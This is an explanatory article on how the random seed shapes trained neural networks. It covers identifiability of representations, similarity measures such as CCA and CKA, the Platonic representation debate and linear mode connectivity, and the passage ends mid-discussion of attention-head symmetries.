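# Near-degenerate solutions and the dependence of learned representations on the random seed

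## What does the random seed decide when several solutions fit equally well?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program runs examples through the network, combines the errors into a single number, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that number, repeating these steps many times. The number is called the training loss, and it is the objective that training minimizes. For most modern networks, many different settings of the weights bring the objective to almost the same low value. These settings are called near-degenerate solutions. Since the objective barely distinguishes between them, the one a given network ends up with depends on other factors, and chance is a large part of these.

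The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. A run is one complete training from one seed, and a seed sweep is many runs that differ only in their seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) carried out a seed sweep on Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, because they worried that conclusions from a single run may mislead.

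The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which says how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size. Most training uses a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, so the order of the data can matter. The rule gives only the downhill direction from the current weights and doesn't specify which low point to reach.

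Whether two runs differ also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Models are usually checked on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but play no part in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on this check. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies scored 75.9% on held-out images, give or take 0.11 points, so the check gives almost no ground for choosing among them. Such models can still differ on shifted inputs, which depart from the training data in some systematic way, such as noisier photographs or scans from another hospital's machine.

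### A model with two weights

The whole effect already appears in a model small enough to work by hand. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is y = x₁. The second input is a near-copy of the first: x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of size e. If x₁ has mean zero and variance 1, the average squared error is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + e²w₂²

When e = 0, the two inputs are identical in every training example, so the second term vanishes and every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The gradient is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.3) converges to (1.1, −0.1), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.5) converges to (0.3, 0.7). Both start with a loss of 0.16 and end at zero. The two models also make identical predictions on held-out examples, since x₁ = x₂ in those too.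 But on the new input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1, the first model outputs 1.1 and the second outputs 0.3.

The seed still matters when the solutions are only nearly tied. With e = 0.01, the objective has a single best point at (1, 0), because any weight on the noisy copy slightly increases the loss. The loss surface is a long valley with a curvature of about 4 across it and e² = 0.0001 along it. At equal distances from the minimum, the gradient along the valley is therefore about 40,000 times weaker than the gradient across it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the valley floor shrinks by 40% at every step, while the distance to (1, 0) along the floor takes some 69,000 steps to halve, and anyone monitoring the loss would have stopped training long before then.

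With e back at 0, we can add a little weight decay, a common term in the objective that penalizes large weights. Here it is 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²). Among the pairs that sum to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares. The difference between the weights, which training could not change before, now shrinks by 0.2% per step, so both runs end at the same weights.

| Objective | Start | After 5,000 steps | Squared error in training | Output on (1, 0) |
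|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | (0.9, −0.3) | (1.1, −0.1) | 0 | 1.1 |
| e = 0 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 | 0.3 |
| e = 0.01 | (0.9, −0.3) | (1.095, −0.095) | 0.000001 | 1.10 |
| e = 0.01 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.334, 0.666) | 0.00004 | 0.33 |
| e = 0 with weight decay | either | (0.4975, 0.4975) | 0.00003 | 0.50 |

With weight decay, the runs agreed on a wrong answer, since the correct output on (1, 0) is still 1. Much the same would happen with e = 0.01, because a penalty of 0.01 far outweighs a preference of 0.0001. Agreement between runs is evidence that something in the set-up determines the solution, but that may be the penalty, with little influence from the data.

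At least the valley shape of the two-weight picture seems to carry over to real networks. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the loss of language models as a river valley, in which training bounces quickly between the hillsides and moves slowly along the river. It uses a two-variable model of the same form as the two-weight picture, with a fast variable across the valley and a slow one along it. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) treats this shape as a common feature of training losses. Unlike in the two-weight picture, however, much of the real progress in these accounts comes from the slow movement along the river, so a nearly flat direction may still be important.

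### Selection by the objective, by the start and by the path

With weight decay, the objective has one lowest point that training can reach in reasonable time, and every run goes there. In the bare example with e = 0, the initial weights determine the solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theorem. For a linear model with more weights than examples and a loss such as squared error, gradient descent that reaches zero loss ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that the inputs span. In the two-weight model, every input is a multiple of (1, 1), so the weights can only move along that direction. Training doesn't change the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the data, as *Direction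 Matters* (2020) notes. A suitable start can therefore steer gradient descent to any chosen solution, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) points out.

In this linear setting, the step size and the order of the data don't affect where gradient descent ends. The same is true of mirror descent, a family of methods that generalizes gradient descent to other measures of distance between weights, but not of every method. Gunasekar and colleagues also take a single training example, input (1, 2) with answer 1, and apply natural gradient descent, here in a form that multiplies each weight's update by the weight's current value. From (1, 1), one step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.2), while infinitesimally small steps lead to (0.5, 0.25). The loss is zero at both points, and the objective and start are the same, so the difference comes from the path.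 No equally clean theorem is known for deep networks, where both the start and the path could affect which solution training reaches.

Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call a model's sensitivity to such details of training path dependence. When it is high, explaining a finished model requires following the order in which its parts formed. The end result is overdetermined when path dependence is low, so one can reason from the objective and the data alone. They stay mostly agnostic about which case holds for real networks. There may be no single answer, since a small penalty moves the two-weight model from one regime to the other.

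Equally good solutions also arise without an artificial duplicate input. D'Amour and colleagues fit a textbook epidemic model to simulated case counts from the early weeks of an outbreak. The model has a transmission rate β and an infectious period D, but early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. By the standard formula for the model, infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

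D'Amour and colleagues use this to diagnose why models fail. If a misleading cue in the training data improves the score, models trained identically except for the seed should all fail in the same way, because the objective rewards using the cue. If they fail in different ways, the objective did not determine which solution they learned.

### What "the same solution" can mean

A network processes its input in layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A representation is the activations that encode an input, together with the geometry they form across inputs. A feature is a piece of that geometry, usually a direction, that corresponds to a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behavior. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that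 carries out an identifiable computation. Most language models are transformers. Their components include attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Every component reads from the residual stream, a running sum at each position, and adds its results to it.

Two runs with equal loss may compute the same function with different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights rearranges the network's weights without changing its output for any input. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) names this symmetry as one reason that comparing runs is hard. Transformers have other symmetries, such as rotations of the residual stream. If unit 12 were swapped with another unit, a claim that unit 12 detects curves would fail, but a claim that some unit detects curves would still hold.

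They may instead produce the same outputs on the training data in different ways internally. With e = 0, the model at (1.1, −0.1) overshoots on x₁ and subtracts a little of x₂, while the model at (0.3, 0.7) gets most of its answer from x₂. Reordering cannot turn one into the other. Larger networks could even run different algorithms that agree on every input, a possibility researchers have studied closely in networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face).

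Or the runs may compute different functions whose losses happen to be nearly equal. With e = 0.01, the two models disagree slightly even on training examples. Two models with the same average loss can disagree much more than this, because they can make equally large errors on different inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analyze a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed. Two independent draws of that layer give the same average error on held-out data, but the resulting functions are nearly as different as that error allows.

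People confuse these cases because neither weight distance nor loss reliably separates them. Two sets of weights can be far apart even if they differ only by a relabelling, and two models can have the same loss but compute different functions. Which case applies can also change as the range of inputs widens. At e = 0, the two models are indistinguishable wherever x₁ = x₂ but clearly different elsewhere.

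### A finding about the data, or about one run?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. A researcher who applied it to the two-weight models would find that one model subtracts a small share of x₂ and the other relies mainly on x₂. Both findings are correct, and setting x₂ to zero would confirm each of them, but neither would replicate across seeds because the architecture and the data don't determine the individual weights. The finding that would replicate is that the weights sum to 1, which holds in every successful run. Under weight decay, the finding that the model uses both inputs equally would also replicate, because the penalty favors equal weights.

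The hope that findings carry over between models is called universality. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, appeared in several image classifiers. They thought that if the claim were false, circuits research could continue but would have to focus on a handful of important models. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge, and judge the strong version less well supported.

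Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single moment of its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a small language model from OpenAI, they typically don't know whether another seed would have produced it. The paper adds that a study across seeds implicitly treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. That is sensible for someone who wants general laws of learning, but those peculiarities may be what matters to someone who has to vouch for a particular deployed model. Either way, the researcher needs to know whether a finding is about the architecture and the data or about that run.

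## If two models give almost the same outputs, must their representations match?

A theorem could in principle settle whether a finding is specific to one run, so that nobody has to train a second model. A representation is identifiable if the model's outputs determine it up to a stated class of changes, such as rotations, that leave the outputs unchanged. Two runs with the same outputs must then have the same representation, up to those changes. This holds for the last layer of most language models when the outputs are exactly equal, but it can fail completely when they are only almost equal, at least if closeness is measured by the training loss.

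### What exactly equal outputs guarantee

Many models turn an input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and hold another vector g(y), the unembedding, for every possible answer y. The probability of an answer depends on the dot product of the two:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all answers y′)

The dot products are called logits. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and f(x) is the final activation. Many image classifiers have the same form.

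The representations of two such models can differ in trivial ways without changing the outputs. For example, if one model's embeddings are twice as long in some direction and its unembeddings are half as long in that direction, every dot product is the same. More generally, multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix A leaves the dot products unchanged if the unembeddings are multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also has no effect on the probabilities. The linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate from earlier work in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, shows that the representations of models with the same outputs can differ in no other way.

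The theorem assumes that the model is diverse. Let M be the number of dimensions of the representation, and choose a reference input x₀ and a reference answer y₀. The model is diverse if M of the differences f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, and so are M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀). Each set of differences then spans all M dimensions. Diversity requires more than M possible answers, which language models have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with roughly a thousand dimensions.

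The proof is short. Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every answer the same probability on every input. Take logarithms and subtract the log-probability of y₀. The normalizing sum cancels, which leaves

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

We can write this equation for M answers whose differences are linearly independent, and put those differences into the columns of a matrix L (L′ for the other model). The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Diversity makes L invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input. The diversity of the embeddings then makes A invertible. The argument doesn't depend on the layers that compute f, so the two models could have different architectures, provided that M and the list of answers match.

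Some interpretability findings would carry over from one model to the other under this guarantee. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is true. If a probe works on one model's final embeddings, an equally good probe exists for the other model, because the probe's weights can absorb the matrix A. Claims about a single unit, or claims that two concepts lie at right angles, may not carry over, because A can mix units and change angles.

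### How near-equality breaks the guarantee

Separately trained models almost never produce exactly the same outputs. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)) over inputs and over answers drawn from the first model. It equals the second model's extra cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p for the correct answer) on data generated by the first. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' embeddings remain far from any linear relation.

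A case with two dimensions and four answers is enough to see how. The construction goes as follows:

1. In the first model, let the unembeddings of answers E, N, W and S point east, north, west and south, each with length ρ. Every input has an embedding of length 1 that points the same way as the unembedding of its correct answer.
2. To make the second model, swap two unembeddings, so that W's points south and S's points west.
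3. Move the embeddings with them. Inputs with answer W now lie in the south and inputs with answer S in the west, so every input is still lined up with its own answer.
4. Let ρ grow, and leave the embeddings alone.

No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. The E and N inputs stayed where they were, so the map would have to fix both east and north. Any linear map that does this fixes every vector in the plane, so it would leave the W inputs at west, but they moved to south.

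For a W input, the first model's logits are ρ for W, 0 for N and S, and −ρ for E. The second model's are ρ for W, 0 for E and S, and −ρ for N. The models assign the same probabilities to W and S and differ only in how unlikely they make E and N. As ρ grows, the probabilities of E and N shrink exponentially, while the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each grows only in proportion to ρ. The KL divergence is ρ(1 − e^−ρ)/(e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ), which is 0.13 at ρ = 3, 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.001 at ρ = 9. By symmetry, it is the same for the other inputs.

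The general proof covers two or more dimensions and needs at least M + 1 answers. It also spreads out the embeddings within each cluster. Two inputs on either side of a border between clusters can then be arbitrarily close in the first model and far apart in the second, so not even a continuous map can go from the first model's embeddings to the second's.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind in two dimensions, with the unembeddings evenly spaced around a circle. In their results below, a mean CCA of 1 means the embeddings are linearly related, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. The last column gives another distance between the output distributions, which the next part explains.

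| Unembedding length ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA of the embeddings | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

A corollary applies this to the training loss. If every input in a dataset has only one correct answer, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. Image labels usually meet this condition, but the same text can have several continuations, so the corollary doesn't apply directly to a language model's training loss. The same mechanism could still operate in language models, because nearly all of the vocabulary is implausible in most contexts.

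### Distances that do control the representation

A small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee similar representations, because KL divergence weights each answer by its probability. It therefore gives almost no weight to the relative order of unlikely answers, although that order shapes the geometry of the representations. Nielsen and colleagues propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which uses log-probabilities without this weighting. For each answer, it divides each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary in that model, subtracts one model's results from the other's, and takes the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. The distance combines the largest such value with the corresponding quantity computed across answers and two small terms that make it a proper metric.

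If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where the maximum dissimilarity is 1. The dissimilarity is one minus the average covariance between matched directions, after a rescaling that uses the unembeddings. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 in two dimensions but 0.0005 in a thousand, so in its current form it would be of little use for a language model.

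A follow-up by largely the same group uses a simpler quantity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, center each model's logits and take the average squared difference d² between them. They prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of their M main directions. In the four-answer example, d² is 2ρ², which grows while the KL divergence vanishes.

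A very small KL divergence can give the same guarantee only if no answer is ever too improbable. When every probability is at least τ, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Two language models would need a KL divergence of about 0.00000004 or less for this inequality to guarantee even d² ≤ 1. The dependence on τ is provably close to the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

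### Does training find such pairs?

The theorem establishes that dissimilar pairs exist. Somebody built them by hand, and gradient descent might never go near them.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the final layer only two dimensions so they could plot it. Automobiles lay next to trucks in all ten runs, and cats next to dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbors in only five runs, and frogs lay between them in four of the other five. In one pair of runs, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, but between automobiles and horses in the other. That pair had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between their representations was only 0.55.

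This looks like the construction, with clusters swapped as a block, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13, larger than any value in the table above, so their outputs were not close. The models have nearly equal loss but compute different functions, which is easier to find. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into roughly a circle, where each class has only two neighbors and some of the ordering is bound to be arbitrary.

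A second experiment in the same paper used small networks trained to classify points in the plane by their angle, with 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. Only runs with more than 90% accuracy were kept, which with six classes left 16 runs at the narrowest width and all 20 at the widest. Wider networks had smaller log-likelihood variance distances between runs and more similar representations, and both quantities also varied less from pair to pair. So extra capacity seems to make training less likely to produce the pathological pairs, at least on this toy task. Whether extra capacity also makes predictions vary less is a separate question.

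Distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs, provides better evidence that training can reach dissimilar solutions. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic bird images to predict both the species and an attribute such as crest color, each with 33 possible values. Students then learned from the teacher's output distribution by minimizing either the KL divergence or the difference in logits. Each figure is an average over five teachers, with five students per teacher.

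| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get the attribute right 3% of the time. The KL student therefore matched its teacher on the task but retained almost nothing of what a probe could read from the teacher's final layer. A second run of the teacher would be a different case because it would also be trained on the attribute labels. The logit-trained students also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it, so the KL students could have matched the teacher's outputs more closely. A drawback of matching logits is that the student must also copy the teacher's logits for very unlikely answers, which may be noise.

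Ordinary training may well produce more similar representations than the theory guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues note that others have observed linearly similar representations in networks trained with plain cross-entropy, and suggest that something beyond the loss, perhaps the early phase of learning, makes them similar.

All of these theorems concern the final embeddings and unembeddings. No comparable identifiability result exists for the intermediate layers, where researchers look for most circuits, and finding one is an open problem. Even if two models had exactly equal outputs, these theorems would not constrain their intermediate layers.

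### How the similarity measures work, and why they disagree

The discussion so far has relied heavily on mean CCA. Canonical correlation analysis finds one direction in each representation such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. Mean CCA averages the correlations. Any invertible linear map leaves it unchanged, which suits the identifiability theorem, but a direction that carries almost no variance gets the same weight as one that carries nearly all of it. Mean CCA can also be 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings of two models that have different outputs, because it compares the embeddings separately from the unembeddings.

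Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs. For each network, take the dot product between the centered activations of every pair of inputs and arrange the results in a table K. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Rotating a representation or rescaling all of it doesn't change CKA, but stretching it along one direction does. Directions with large variance dominate the score.

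A third option is to fit a linear regression that predicts one network's activations from the other's and report the share of variance explained. Like CCA, this measure allows any linear map, but low-variance directions in the target hardly affect the result. The measure is also asymmetric. If network A encodes everything in B and more, A predicts B perfectly but B predicts A badly.

Two invented pairs of networks, each with 100 uncorrelated directions, show how far apart the scores can be. In the stretched pair, the networks are identical except that one direction is 100 times longer in the second. In the pair with a shared direction, both networks have one direction in common with a standard deviation of 100, and the other 99 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, are unrelated. With unlimited inputs the scores are:

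| Pair | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Variance explained by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Shared direction | 0.01 | 1.00 | 99% |

All of these numbers are correct, but they have different uses. CCA is more useful for finding out whether every linear probe would carry over, and CKA for finding out which inputs the network treats as broadly alike. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues argue for preferring CKA in general because the relative scale of activations matters for the task, and because a stretch changes how gradient descent behaves but a rotation does not. Nielsen and colleagues reply only that their own measure suits their theorem, and they regard the best choice as an open question.

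Training can produce stretched pairs like this one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyze a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the quantity EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant, as w₁ − w₂ did in the two-weight model. The initial weights therefore determine how the representation is stretched. Two runs from independent random starts can reach the same best reconstruction, yet with probability 1 their CKA is below 1, and more data doesn't change this. Their CCA would still be 1, because an invertible linear map relates the two representations. Adding weight decay makes the stretch the same in every run. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in the autoencoder, but several predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's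 assumptions.

### Do networks converge anyway?

However, there is a large body of evidence that quite different networks learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or training data, and even between image and text models. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and it resembles the strong version of universality. If it were fully true, the seed should matter less as models improve.

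Supporters consider it settled that representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming" but concedes that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to.

The most specific criticism, made in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), concerns the similarity expected by chance. CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero, and it rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For random numbers in 8,192 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, a formula from Shi and colleagues gives a CKA of about 0.89. Studies also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors deep models because they have more pairs of layers to choose from.

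Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer corresponded, repeated the analysis, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured neighbor overlap, the share of each input's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Its chance level is about k/n for n inputs, or 1% in their set-up, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and present this "Aristotelian" hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one.

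Shi and colleagues doubt that the correction settles the matter, because calibrating the best match over all layers subtracts a baseline that grows with model size, and this can reverse a real trend. On the first LLaMA language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the CKA trend kept its sign, so convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question. The evidence from neighbors is also in question, since Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap collapses on much larger sets of inputs if k stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale, since the ten nearest neighbors among a million inputs are far closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relational structure from distances, and by Shi and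 colleagues' account its evidence for global convergence comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this evidence mostly repeats the evidence from neighbors.

Other critics accept the similarity but dispute its meaning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and finds a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. On that evidence, training makes models less alike, and the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. However, the two scores may not be directly comparable, because the chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively fill, and training can change that. *The Concept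 of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. That objection matters little when comparing a model with a second training run, because the question is only whether their representations are similar.

Most of this evidence compares models that differ in more than their seed, so it may understate how well two runs of one model agree. Shi and colleagues also analyze contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together. In their idealized version, two networks trained with different contrastive objectives end up with distances in the same order but of different sizes, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues report. Two networks trained with the same objective also agree on the sizes as the amount of data grows. In the linear autoencoder, however, the initial weights alone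 can leave two runs with different distances, no matter how much data they are trained on. Only comparisons between actual runs can settle which of these idealized models better resembles a large network.

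## Are separately trained networks different solutions, or one solution in different coordinates?

CKA and its relatives compare two networks by their activations. A more direct test is to average their weights number by number and see whether the resulting network still works. Some changes to the weights, such as reordering the hidden units, leave every output unchanged. If two runs differ only by one of these function-preserving symmetries, undoing it makes their weights identical, so the averaged network works as well as either original. If the average fails under every symmetry anyone tries, the runs may have found different solutions.

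Researchers usually check the whole straight line between the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B. With λ running from 0 to 1, the loss barrier is

barrier = maximum over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

The barrier between two trained networks is how far the loss L rises above the interpolated loss of the endpoints along the straight line between their weights. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, where a "mode" is a set of trained weights with low loss. A basin is a low-loss region in which a barrier-free straight line joins every pair of members.

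A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to produce a barrier. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network then adds the two results. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and the output is x. Swapping the units turns both pairs into (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But halfway between the two networks every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. If the correct answer is x and x has mean zero and variance 1, the loss rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 along the straight line between the networks. This barrier is as high as the loss of a network that ignores its input, and swapping the second network's units back removes it.

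### Curved paths and straight lines

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. each reported curved paths of nearly constant loss between trained image classifiers. This phenomenon, called mode connectivity, didn't fit the common picture of trained networks as isolated minima separated by regions of high loss.

The original evidence for low-loss paths between independently trained networks was weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, report that a bug in the Garipov group's training script kept the solutions close together, so the published paths didn't join independent runs. They also ran the Draxler group's method four times on CIFAR-10, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. For comparison, a trained network has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3.

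Their own method works better. It moves one layer a small step toward the destination, rescales it (because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them), retrains briefly, and repeats, taking the layers in the order data flows through them. For each of three main architectures, the training loss stayed below 0.1 over at least ten pairs of runs, and one carefully tuned path stayed below 0.006. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found similar paths between differently seeded image generators and between models that match images to text.

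However, a curved path is weak evidence that its endpoints are the same solution. Every intermediate point is a newly trained network, so the path may pass through many different solutions. In one of Tian and colleagues' image classifiers, the test loss rose along the path even though the training loss stayed low. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case. They trained GPT-2-style language models with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and joined them by a path with one learned bend. At the points they list, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the stable rank of the weights, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over directions, rose from 61 to 140. They also constructed a dataset and a network with two hidden units for which any path from the AdamW solutions to the Muon solutions must reach a loss of at least 1/2, so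 the low-loss region isn't always connected.

A straight line is a stricter test because the points on it are not retrained. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that runs which share their early training can end up linearly connected. According to the summary in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023), simple fully connected networks needed only the same initial weights, while larger vision models also had to share the first part of training. Runs with entirely separate seeds usually have a large loss barrier between them.

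Differences in coordinates alone can cause much of such a barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues trained eight-layer linear networks on handwritten digits. Such a network multiplies its input by a single matrix, the product of its layers. The training loss is convex in that product, so averaging two networks' products can't raise the loss above the average of their losses. But averaging two networks layer by layer raised the error rate by 74 percentage points when they had started from the same weights and been trained with the Adam optimizer on differently ordered data. When they were trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead, the increase was 0.06 points. The Adam barrier therefore comes from how the two networks divide the product among their layers, which doesn't affect what either network computes.

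### Reordering the units

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independent runs differ mainly in the order of their units, and that once the units are aligned, nearly all solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds lie in one basin. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 possible orders, too many to try. Ainsworth and colleagues instead paired units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, a procedure called weight matching, and found support for the conjecture in ResNets, though it still has no general proof.

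*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a network without nonlinearities has l square layers and the data have full rank, its zero-loss solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, with no zero-loss path, straight or curved, between them. In the simplest case, w₂w₁ = 1, the weights are either both positive or both negative, and a path from one case to the other would have to pass through zero, where the product is no longer 1. When each layer has at least two units, any two solutions can be brought into the same piece by reordering units, which guarantees a curved zero-loss path between them but not a straight one.

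### Why transformers need more than reordering

A transformer also has continuous symmetries, and the largest concerns the residual stream. The stream at one position is a row vector x. Before a component reads the stream, a normalization step called RMSNorm divides x by its root-mean-square size, giving norm(x). The component multiplies norm(x) by a reading matrix W_in, applies some operation F, multiplies by a writing matrix W_out, and adds the result to x.

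Now let G be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection, so that GGᵀ = I. Multiply the token embeddings by G, replace every reading matrix with GᵀW_in, and replace every writing matrix with W_outG. The stream begins as xG instead of x. Since G doesn't change lengths, norm(xG) = norm(x)G, and the component receives

norm(xG)GᵀW_in = norm(x)GGᵀW_in = norm(x)W_in

This is exactly what it received before. It therefore computes the same thing and writes its old result multiplied by G, so the stream becomes

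xG + F(norm(x)W_in)W_outG = (x + F(norm(x)W_in)W_out)G

The new stream is the old one rotated. The same argument applies at every later component, and the output layer, which also reads through Gᵀ, returns the original logits. A general invertible matrix wouldn't work, because it would change the lengths that the normalization divides by. Many models use LayerNorm, a variant that also subtracts the mean and applies learned scales, but these models can be converted exactly to the simpler form by folding the extra steps into neighboring matrices.

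Attention heads have two kinds of freedom. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Within a head, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine which positions attend to which, but only their product W_QW_Kᵀ enters the calculation. Any invertible matrix M can go in between:

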